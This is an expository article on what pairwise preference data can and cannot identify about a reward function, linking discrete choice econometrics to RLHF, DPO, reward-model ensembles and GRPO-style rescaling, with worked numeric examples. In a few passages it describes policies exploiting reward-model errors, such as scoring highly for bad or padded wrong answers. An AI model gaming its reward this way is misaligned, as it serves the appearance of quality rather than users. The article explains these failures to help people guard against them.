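# What Preference Comparisons Reveal About a Reward Function: Identification in Discrete Choice and Reward Learning

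## Utility, reward and the meaning of identification

In economics, discrete choice analysis infers what people value from the options they pick. Reward learning is the counterpart in artificial intelligence, where researchers fit a numerical score, the reward function, to human judgements and then train a system to score well. Both fields have to ask how much they could learn from people's choices even with unlimited data. Economists call this the problem of identification.

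A single comparison of two chatbot answers is enough to raise the question of identification. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replies with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replies that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check the latest sources. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

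That click is consistent with more than one reward function. The preferred answer was correct and the other was out of date, but the preferred answer was also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. A judge who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about length would both have chosen it. Further comparisons, such as between a short correct answer and a long wrong one, could tell these judges apart. But if clicks depend only on which answer is better and by how much, no number of comparisons between answers to this one question can show whether the judge thought the winner excellent or merely less bad than the other.

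### Utility, reward and noise

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options that the person prefers. A reward function does the same in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For a chatbot, the reward r(x, y) scores response y to prompt x. Utility and reward functions are the same mathematical object, so results about one apply to the other when the assumptions match.

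Rewards can carry ordinal information, which is the order of the options, and cardinal information, which is the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. Suppose one judge gives three answers rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a second judge gives them 3, 1 and 0. The judges agree on the order but not on the relative gaps. This difference affects their choices when chance is involved. A coin flip between the best and worst answers has an expected reward of 1.5 for both judges, so the first would rather have the middle answer for certain and the second would rather flip the coin.

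Economists use the term discrete choice for a choice among separate options. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives the examples of a customer choosing among competing products and a student choosing an answer on a multiple-choice test. People given the same options do not always choose alike. A random utility model accounts for this by splitting each option's utility into a systematic part and a random part, and assuming that the person chooses the option with the highest total. The Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on Daniel McFadden's work distinguishes two interpretations of the random part. The psychologists who first proposed such models treated individual choice as probabilistic, whereas McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and used the random part to represent what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Both interpretations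 lead to the same formulas, so a 70–30 split between two answers could come from one wavering judge or from a population in which 30% firmly disagree with the rest.

To turn utilities into probabilities, the analyst must assume a distribution for the noise. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities take a simple form known as the logit. With two options A and B it reads:

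P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952 and which most reward learning now relies on. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The link function, here the logistic curve, converts a reward difference into a probability. A different noise distribution gives a different link and therefore, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, a different objective for the fitting procedure. An observed share of 73% implies a reward difference of 1 under the logistic link, but about 0.62 under a link based on the standard normal distribution.

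Noise in a judge's choices helps to identify how much better one answer is than another. A judge who never errs picks the better answer every time, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the choices contain only ordinal information. If a judge errs more often when the answers are close, the frequency of the errors reveals the size of the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this point formally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and they stress that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

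### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry model. Developers start with a language model trained on large amounts of text, usually fine-tune it on good example answers written by people, and then carry out three more steps.

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model on these labels. In a common design they take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a component that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, as Liu and colleagues show, this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses.
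3. Developers train the chatbot's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The objective is the average learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from the start. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the policy can shift toward kinds of responses that few training comparisons cover, and earn high scores for bad answers. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one.

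### Identification and estimation

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data. If a quantity differs between two observationally equivalent functions, it is not identified. The data may still narrow it to a set of possible values, which economists call partial identification.

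Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. An operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine whose mileage is either low or high. Rawat treats the mileage as the prompt and the decision as the response. He computes the best policy for a known reward under the penalised objective above, then inverts the formula to calculate a reward from that policy.

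| Mileage | Decision | Original reward | Reward read off the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The two reward columns differ in every row but are observationally equivalent. At low mileage, the reward for keeping the engine is 1.5 higher than the reward for replacing it in both columns, so a Bradley–Terry judge prefers keeping in about 82% of comparisons. At high mileage, the rewards differ by 0.7 in both columns, so the judge prefers the higher-reward action in about 67% of comparisons. The second column lowers both low-mileage rewards by 0.76 and raises both high-mileage rewards by 0.10. Since every comparison is within one mileage grade, these shifts cancel and do not affect the data.

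Estimation is a separate problem, concerning how close a finite sample comes to what unlimited data would show. With a hundred comparisons at low mileage, the observed share would typically miss the true 82% by about four percentage points; with a million, by about 0.04 points. More data reduces this sampling error and brings the estimated gap closer to 1.5, but it does not resolve non-identification, since even a billion comparisons would favour neither column over the other.

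Analysts usually respond with a normalization, a convention that selects one function from a set of equivalent ones. They might set one option's reward to zero, or require the rewards to average zero. Rawat's backward formula contains a normalization, which is why it returns the second column instead of the first. Such a convention is harmless as long as nobody reads the chosen level as a finding. Sometimes, though, a normalization is also an empirical assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) suggests that an outside option, the choice to take none of the alternatives offered, may reasonably receive a reward of zero. This gives a common reference point for comparing situations if the outside option is worth the same in all of them, but that assumption can be wrong.

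Even the gap of 1.5 follows from the 82% only if the logistic link is right, and a different link would give a different gap. As Rawat notes, comparisons identify reward differences only among the options that people compared.

### How the question arose in two fields

The random utility model began in psychology with L. L. Thurstone's 1927 paper "A Law of Comparative Judgement." R. Duncan Luce published a theory of probabilistic choice in 1959, and Jacob Marschak published a paper on binary choice and random utility in 1960. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on all three to build a practical method for economists, the conditional logit model, which he published in 1974.

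McFadden's test case was the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, estimated the weights they put on factors such as cost and waiting time, and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. By his own account, the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and their use of buses once BART was running. An accurate forecast of choices is therefore weak evidence that the individual weights behind it are correct.

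John Rust extended the logit model in 1987 to people who plan ahead, and economists have studied identification in such dynamic models ever since. Computer scientists reached the same question from robotics. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, explains any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that widely used versions of the two approaches lead to the same choice probabilities. The two fields interpret the randomness in choices differently, much as McFadden and the psychologists did. Economists attribute it to rewards that the person observes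 and the analyst does not, whereas the computer science models assume a direct preference for varied behaviour. Economists also mainly want to predict responses to new policies, while computer scientists mainly want to train agents.

Paul Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into reward learning on a large scale in 2017, showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics tasks. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes their procedure as a repeated loop of sampling new comparisons of recent behaviour, fitting the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, and training the policy on the learned reward. Each clip is part of a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A chatbot's response is also a trajectory, with each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action, and this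 allowed the method to carry over to language models.

### Comparing the ambiguity of the data with the needs of a use

Researchers in reward learning have often dealt with non-identification by adding assumptions until only one reward function remains. Skalse and colleagues instead follow econometricians such as Charles Manski, who describe what stays ambiguous under the assumptions one is willing to make. They then ask whether the ambiguity affects the intended use. It does not if every change to the reward function that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result of that use unchanged. Any reward function that fits unlimited data will then serve that use as well as the true one. In symbols, let f(R) be the data that reward function R produces and g(R) the result someone wants to compute from R. The use tolerates the ambiguity exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every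 pair of reward functions.

In the engine example, whether the comparisons determine the reward well enough depends on how the reward will be used. A change to the rewards leaves the comparisons the same exactly when it adds one constant to both low-mileage rewards and another to both high-mileage rewards. Such changes do not matter to an operator who only wants the decision with the higher immediate reward at each mileage, because they never alter which decision that is. They do matter to an accountant who wants to know whether keeping the engine is more rewarding at low or at high mileage. Keeping it is more rewarding at low mileage in the original column (1.00 against 0.20) but at high mileage in the second column (0.30 against 0.24). Some of these changes also matter to an operator who plans ahead, because today's decision affects tomorrow's mileage, and making one mileage grade more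 rewarding can change the best plan. Only special patterns of change, including potential shaping, leave the best plan the same for every such planner.

The test shows why an unidentified quantity often doesn't matter to developers using RLHF. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. It also leaves the trained policy unchanged, because the exact solution rescales the probabilities for each prompt and the constant cancels. But the same reward model would be a poor guide to whether the chatbot serves users better on medical questions than on legal ones, because that requires comparing rewards across prompts, where the constants need not cancel.

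Two further results of Skalse and colleagues make the test easier to apply. First, if an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some use, so is everything computed from that quantity alone. Second, if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other does not, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

The test assumes unlimited data, so developers cannot use it to work out how many comparisons are enough. It also assumes that the data arise as the learning algorithm models them, which Skalse and colleagues think is unlikely to hold perfectly in practice. If judges' errors do not follow the assumed curve, a reward model can pass the test and still converge to the wrong reward differences.

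## What is proved when the noise distribution is known

A reward is easiest to learn from a single judge whose errors follow a distribution that the analyst knows exactly. Enough comparisons then determine the size of every reward difference, but not the reward's zero point or unit. Train's textbook attributes both gaps to the fact that utility has no natural level or scale.

### From Gumbel noise to reward differences

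In a random utility model, a judge picks option A over option B when r(A) + ε(A) is greater than r(B) + ε(B), where r is the reward and ε is the noise. Suppose the noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−exp(−t)). If d is the reward difference r(A) − r(B), the judge picks A whenever ε(B) is less than ε(A) + d.

Now hold the noise on A at some value e. The chance that the judge picks A is then exp(−exp(−(e + d))). The overall probability is the average of this chance over all values of e, with each value weighted by its Gumbel density, exp(−e) · exp(−exp(−e)). Substituting u = exp(−e) turns the average into a simple integral over u from zero to infinity:

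P(A preferred to B) = ∫ exp(−u) · exp(−u · exp(−d)) du = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the starting point for learning rewards from preferences.

The formula also works in reverse. If A wins with probability P, the reward difference is log(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Comparisons therefore identify the reward difference between any two options the judge compares directly. They also identify the difference between options linked only by a chain of comparisons, because the differences along the chain add up.

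This additivity makes the model testable. Three options have three pairwise probabilities but only two independent reward differences. If A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with the same probability, the odds are 2.718 to 1 each time. The model implies odds of 7.389 to 1 that A beats C, a probability of 0.881. If A beat C only 80% of the time in a very large sample, no reward function could fit the data under this link.

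### Why the zero point and the unit stay open

Adding the same number k to every reward leaves every choice unchanged. The judge then picks A when r(A) + k + ε(A) exceeds r(B) + k + ε(B), and k cancels. Choices therefore depend on rewards only through their differences, and this holds for any noise distribution, not only the Gumbel.

Multiplying all the rewards and noise terms by the same positive number λ does not change any choice. The judge then picks A when λ(r(A) + ε(A)) exceeds λ(r(B) + ε(B)), and dividing both sides by λ gives back the original condition. Choices therefore reveal reward differences only relative to the spread of the noise.

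Three options with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 illustrate both results:

| Pair | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | Rewards 7, 6, 5 | Rewards 4, 2, 0 and noise doubled | Rewards 4, 2, 0 and noise unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

The last column shows that once the analyst fixes the spread of the noise, doubling the rewards changes the predictions, so the data determine the size of the reward differences relative to that spread. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the spread by using the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a variance of about 1.64. An analyst who set the variance to 1 instead would divide every reward by 1.28 and report 1.56, 0.78 and 0, but would predict the same choices.

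A fitted reward combines what a judge values with how consistently the judge chooses. If two judges have the same values but one is twice as noisy, the noisier judge's fitted rewards are half as large. This scaling does not affect any ranking when there is one judge and the noise is constant, but noise whose spread varies between comparisons can change rankings.

The derivation also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every option. If the judge tends to overrate confident answers by half a unit, we cannot distinguish that tendency from half a unit of real reward using comparisons alone.

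### A separate constant for every prompt

In ordinary RLHF data, judges compare responses to the same prompt, so the additive constant k can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that the rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give identical preference probabilities for any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt. A dataset with 100,000 different prompts therefore leaves 100,000 constants undetermined.

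A trained reward model still outputs a definite number for every response. The differences between its scores for one prompt reflect the judges' choices, but the overall level for that prompt depends on the network's design, its random starting values and the course of training. Liu and colleagues advise either normalizing the learned reward or interpreting only the comparisons and rankings it implies.

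Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference response per prompt makes the reward function unique. If y₀ is the reference response, the reward of any other response y is r(x, y₀) plus the log-odds that the judge prefers y to y₀, and the data determine those log-odds. But uniqueness does not make scores comparable between prompts. Suppose the reference response is a polite refusal with a reward of zero. A refusal is a poor answer to a question about cooking but a good answer to a request for help with a poisoning, so a score of zero represents a different level of quality for each prompt.

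### How the constant cancels in DPO

The prompt constant is the reason that developers can train a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method for this, known as DPO. They start from the exact solution of the penalised RLHF objective, in which τ is the weight of the penalty and π_ref the reference policy:

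π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of response y₂ from that of response y₁:

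r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = τ · log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − τ · log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each observed preference in terms of the policy alone. Developers can then adjust the policy directly to make the judges' choices as probable as possible, without computing Z(x).

Dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form τ · log(π / π_ref). DPO therefore discards only a term that depends on the prompt alone, which the comparisons cannot identify.

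The same formula gives the rewards that Rawat inferred from the best policy in the engine-replacement example. The calculation starts from the true rewards (1.00 and −0.50 at low mileage, 0.20 and −0.50 at high mileage) and a penalty weight of 0.5.

| Mileage | Decision | Reference policy | exp(r/τ) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 0.60 | 7.389 | 4.433 | 0.968 |
| Low | Replace | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.147 | 0.032 |
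| High | Keep | 0.40 | 1.492 | 0.597 | 0.730 |
| High | Replace | 0.60 | 0.368 | 0.221 | 0.270 |

The products add up to Z = 4.5806 at low mileage and Z = 0.8175 at high mileage, so τ · log Z is 0.7609 and −0.1008, respectively. The reward τ · log(π / π_ref) omits this term, so it is 0.7609 below the true reward for both low-mileage decisions and 0.1008 above it for both high-mileage decisions. Both rewards give the same preference probabilities.

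Z is large where the reference policy earns high rewards, as it does at low mileage by keeping the engine 60% of the time. The inverted reward therefore measures each decision against what the reference policy would typically earn at that mileage, and loses the information that low mileage is better than high mileage. The size of the errors also depends on the reference policy. If it instead chose each decision half the time, the same true rewards would give errors of −0.678 and 0.036.

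### Training a policy on the learned reward

Prompt constants do not change the best policy under the penalised objective if the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. This condition can fail in a long conversation, because the chatbot's earlier replies influence later prompts.

The level of the reward can still affect how smoothly training runs. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, without a suitable baseline, the estimated direction of each training step can vary so much that learning becomes unstable. Subtracting a baseline reduces this variation without changing the target of training.

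Scale behaves differently because the exact solution depends on the reward only through r/τ. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty weight τ. In the engine example, doubling the rewards and leaving τ at 0.5 raises the probability of keeping a low-mileage engine from 96.8% to 99.8%. Doubling τ as well brings it back to 96.8%. Developers who try several penalty weights and keep the one that works best do not need to know the unit of the reward. But a weight that worked for one reward model may be too strong or too weak for another, for instance if noisier judges made the second model's fitted rewards smaller.

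The same reasoning extends to other uses:

| Use of the learned reward | Effect of changing the prompt constants | Effect of changing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | None | None |
| Training a policy with a penalty | None | None if the penalty weight changes in proportion |
| Comparing two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts | None on the difference | Changes the size of the difference but not its sign |
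| Comparing scores between prompts | Can reverse the order | None on the order |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes which responses pass | Changes which responses pass, unless the cut-off is zero |
| Adding several reward models together | None within a prompt | Can reverse the order |
| Taking the minimum or median of several reward models | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order |

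### Comparing prompts and setting thresholds

A developer might use scores for routing, which sends a question to a stronger and more expensive model when the first answer scores badly, or for safety gating, which blocks any answer whose safety score falls below a cut-off. Both compare a raw score with a fixed number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score has no probabilistic meaning, and that both uses need a further calibration step to turn scores into probabilities. That step requires information that cannot be recovered from the original comparisons, such as labels that mark individual answers as correct or incorrect.

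One remedy is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes this to improve the labels, since such pairs tend to differ more in reward, which makes annotators' choices more reliable on average. If the same link holds for these comparisons, each one also gives information about the difference between the two prompts' constants. Enough comparisons to connect all the prompts would leave only one unknown constant for the whole dataset. For this to work, annotators must be able to say whether a good recipe is a better answer than a mediocre piece of legal advice, and must use the same standard when they do.

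Another remedy is to let the judge reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this outside option and defines the reward of a response as the log-odds of choosing it over rejection. The reward is then positive if the response is acceptable for its prompt and negative if it is not. Ordinary comparisons cannot give the sign this meaning. Rewards for different prompts are still not comparable if judges are stricter about medical questions than about film recommendations.

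Thresholds also enter through nonlinear transformations of the reward. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wanted training to concentrate on improving poor responses instead of good ones. Suppose judges would prefer one response to a decent reference answer 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between the two responses, but with a penalty weight of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10.

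Wang and colleagues replaced the raw reward with log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref(x) is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. In the example, the factor of 10 falls to about 1.01. The transformed reward is nearly linear in r(x, y) well below the reference score and nearly flat well above it, so it depends heavily on where the reference score lies. Subtracting r_ref(x) removes the prompt constant before log σ is applied.

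They tested this step directly. They trained reward models on human comparisons of dialogue responses and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile among 64 sampled responses to the prompt. The full transformation gave better results than the raw reward at every distance from the starting policy.

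Wang and colleagues also tried each half of the formula alone on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score without bending the reward made no difference, as the theory predicts for a change in prompt constants. Bending the reward around a fixed score of zero did worse than using the raw reward. This also fits the theory, but they suggest another possible reason. Even with meaningful scores, a threshold in the wrong place would either stop training too early or have no effect. Other AI models, not people, judged the responses in these experiments.

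### Combining several reward models

Developers often want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, and they may train a separate reward model for each. When the two scores are added, their prompt constants sum to another prompt constant, which doesn't affect how responses to the same prompt rank. The units are a problem, however, because each score's scale depends on how noisy its judges were. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while response B scores 0 and 3. B has the higher total, 3 to 2. If the harmlessness judges had held the same values but been twice as noisy, B's harmlessness score would have been 1.5, and A would have had the higher total.

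Combining several reward models for the same goal creates a different problem, because adding a constant to all of one model's rewards leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but can change which response the group ranks highest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studies whether such a group, or ensemble, makes it harder for a chatbot to exploit the errors of any single reward model. A cautious developer might score each response by the lowest reward that any member gives it. Suppose one member gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If we add 10 to both of the second member's rewards, the minimum becomes 3 for A and stays at 1 for B, so A wins. With three or more members, the median can also change the ranking in this way. The mean favours A by half a point in both cases.

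Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each compared pair, which pulls the rewards for every prompt toward a common centre. One reason to keep the penalty small is that it also slightly shrinks the reward differences when a prompt has several compared pairs, since the pairwise sums can all be zero only if every reward is zero.

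In their experiments, the 25 reward models trained for each task and model size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet for both summarization and helpful dialogue, two models pretrained from different random seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. A prompt constant cannot change which response is best, so the models disagree about the reward differences between responses, which more comparisons would help settle.

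Wang and colleagues also used their transformation to combine goals. For example, one response might beat the reference answer 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second response's excellent result on one goal makes up for its poor result on the other. The sum of the transformed scores is higher for the balanced response. If judgements on the two goals are independent given the prompt and response, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both, and that probability is about 1.8 times as high for the balanced response. In the experiments, summing the transformed scores outperformed the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards.

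More recent methods rescale the rewards during policy training. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a single reward model, this removes both the prompt constant and the unit. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and then rescale the total. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a study of image generation, notes that the reward with the largest spread then dominates.

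Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, rescale each reward separately before adding them. Their method reached up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on AIME, a mathematics competition, and kept more answers short. Those experiments used automatic checks of correctness, format and length, not rewards learned from human comparisons. *Arena-T2I Hard* comes closer to testing the method on learned rewards. It combines a checklist score for how faithfully an image follows its prompt with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, while training on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore.

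Rescaling replaces one arbitrary unit with another. If a group contains two responses, the rescaled rewards are always −0.71 and 0.71, however small the original gap. Two almost equally safe answers would then differ as much in their safety rewards as a useful answer and a useless one differ in their helpfulness rewards. Separate comparisons of helpfulness and safety do not determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. To learn that, developers would have to ask judges for an overall choice between a more helpful response and a safer one.

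## Which features receive a recoverable weight

Developers often want to know how much each property of an answer, such as correctness or length, contributes to judges' preferences. The usual approach is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, where each φ is a measurable attribute of the prompt or response and each w is its weight:

r(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_k · φ_k(x, y)

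This is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be the square of another feature or the product of two.

### The rank condition

The reward difference between two responses to the same prompt is the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature. If the link function is known, comparisons identify this sum for every pair that judges compare. Each pair therefore gives one linear equation in the weights, and the weights are recoverable if the equations have only one solution.

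To check this, we can put the feature differences in a matrix D, with one row for each compared pair and one column for each of the k features. The comparisons identify the product Dw, so they identify every weight exactly when D has rank k, meaning that no column is zero or a weighted sum of other columns. If the rank is lower, some nonzero vector v satisfies Dv = 0, and the weights w and w + v predict the same choices. The comparisons may still identify a combination of weights c₁w₁ + … + c_kw_k, and they do so exactly when the row (c₁, …, c_k) is a weighted sum of the rows of D. Liu and colleagues likewise note that only the directions of w that affect reward differences are identifiable.

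Suppose a reward has three features: correctness (1 or 0), length in words, and the difficulty of the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the difficulty column of D contains only zeros and any difficulty weight fits the data. Now suppose that judges only ever compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and that the correct answer is always 100 words longer. Every row of D is then (1, 100, 0), and the comparisons identify only the correctness weight plus 100 times the length weight. If the correct answer wins 82% of the time, this sum is 1.5, which many pairs of weights can produce:

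| Correctness weight | Length weight per word | Correct answer wins when 100 words longer | Correct answer wins when 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.005 | 82% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 0 | 0.015 | 82% | 18% |
| 2.0 | −0.005 | 82% | 92% |

The four reward functions make the same predictions for all the data but would train very different chatbots. Under the third, a chatbot would gain nothing from being correct and could earn a high score by padding wrong answers. Comparing two correct answers of different lengths would show which reward function is right. If the longer answer has 100 extra words and wins 62% of the time, the length weight is 0.005 and the correctness weight must be 1.0.

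Assuming that few features matter can sometimes make up for missing variation. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) studies rankings in which each item has its own constant and at most d of the feature weights are nonzero. The condition for identification then applies to every set of up to 2d features, instead of to all the features at once, because two candidate sets of weights with d nonzero entries each can differ in up to 2d places. This assumption would not help in the example above, because even if we knew that only one feature mattered, correctness alone and length alone would fit the comparisons equally well.

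Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated satisfy the rank condition, so unlimited data would separate their weights, but estimates from limited data can be imprecise. In an ordinary regression on two features, a correlation of 0.9 between them makes the variance of each estimated weight about five times as large as with no correlation.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show the consequences for reward models trained on text. They generated preferences from a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between these two scores in the training data. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A test on data similar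 to the training data would have missed most of the problem. In UltraFeedback, the dataset they used, the two scores naturally have a correlation of 0.63.

### Rules from discrete choice

Economists have worked out what the rank condition means for the kinds of variables that commonly appear in choice models. Their rules carry over to rewards:

| Rule | Example from travel | Counterpart in reward learning |
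|---|---|---|
| An attribute that varies between options can receive a weight | Fare, travel time | Correctness, length |
| An attribute of the chooser or situation cancels unless it interacts with an attribute of the option | Traveller's age | Prompt difficulty, user's expertise |
| With A labelled options, A − 1 constants can be estimated | One constant for car against bus | Three constants for four chatbots |
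| Ratios of weights do not depend on the scale of utility | Dollars per hour saved | Extra words per correct answer |

SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual, explains the second and third rules with a commuter who chooses between a car and a bus. Each option can have a constant that captures the average effect of everything the model leaves out. Adding the same number to both constants does not change the choice probabilities, so the analyst sets one to zero and interprets the other as the appeal of the bus relative to the car. Likewise, the data can show only whether age raises the utility of the bus more than that of the car, not how much it raises the utility of each.

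These rules determine how many weights an analyst can estimate. According to Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, a model with A options, k attributes of the options and m attributes of the chooser has k + m(A − 1) + (A − 1) coefficients. A model of three kinds of public transport that includes fare, travel time and the traveller's income would therefore have 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 coefficients.

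Prompt difficulty is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. The product of difficulty and length does not cancel when the responses differ in length. The weight on this product shows whether judges value extra words more on hard questions. Identifying both this weight and the weight on length alone requires pairs whose responses differ in length at more than one level of difficulty.

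Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompt features rarely have a purely additive effect, so leaving them out of a reward model is usually a mistake. In one of their examples, the best level of conciseness is higher for summaries than for creative writing. If z is conciseness and γ is the best level for a given task, the reward is β(z − γ)², with β negative. This expands to βz² − 2βγz + βγ², and the last term cancels because it is the same for both responses. Comparisons can identify the weights on z² and z, and dividing the second by −2 times the first gives γ. They can therefore identify the ideal conciseness for each task, but not how good an ideally concise answer is. The average conciseness of the two responses must also vary across pairs. If it is always the same, the differences in z² are a fixed multiple of the differences in z, and the rank condition fails.

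Small and Verhoef (2007), in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, point out that the constant for a labelled option stands for whatever the recorded attributes fail to explain, so it is especially likely to reflect the circumstances of one sample. It also cannot be used to predict demand for a new option. This matters more in reward learning than in transport, because nearly every response a chatbot writes is new. A separate constant for each response in the training data would not help to score the next one, so a reward model has to rely on features that old and new responses share.

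Constants can also absorb the effects of features. For example, a leaderboard might give each chatbot a constant and rank the chatbots by pairwise votes. A chatbot's network size is the same in all its responses, so its constant includes any effect of size. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, notes that such fixed features need extra constraints. Response length varies from one answer to the next, so it can receive a weight unless that variation only reflects differences between chatbots. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states the general condition. With n + 1 items, one constant set to zero and p features, the combined matrix for constants and features must have rank n + p.

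### Trade-off rates

Since the unit of a reward is arbitrary, a length weight of 0.005 means little by itself. Its ratio to another weight is more informative, because doubling the noise halves both weights and leaves the ratio unchanged. Small and Verhoef say such ratios are often the most economically meaningful result of a choice model. If a traveller's utility falls by 0.5 for each dollar of cost and by 0.1 for each minute of travel, saving a minute is worth 20 cents, or $12 an hour. Governments use such figures to decide whether a faster road or railway is worth its cost.

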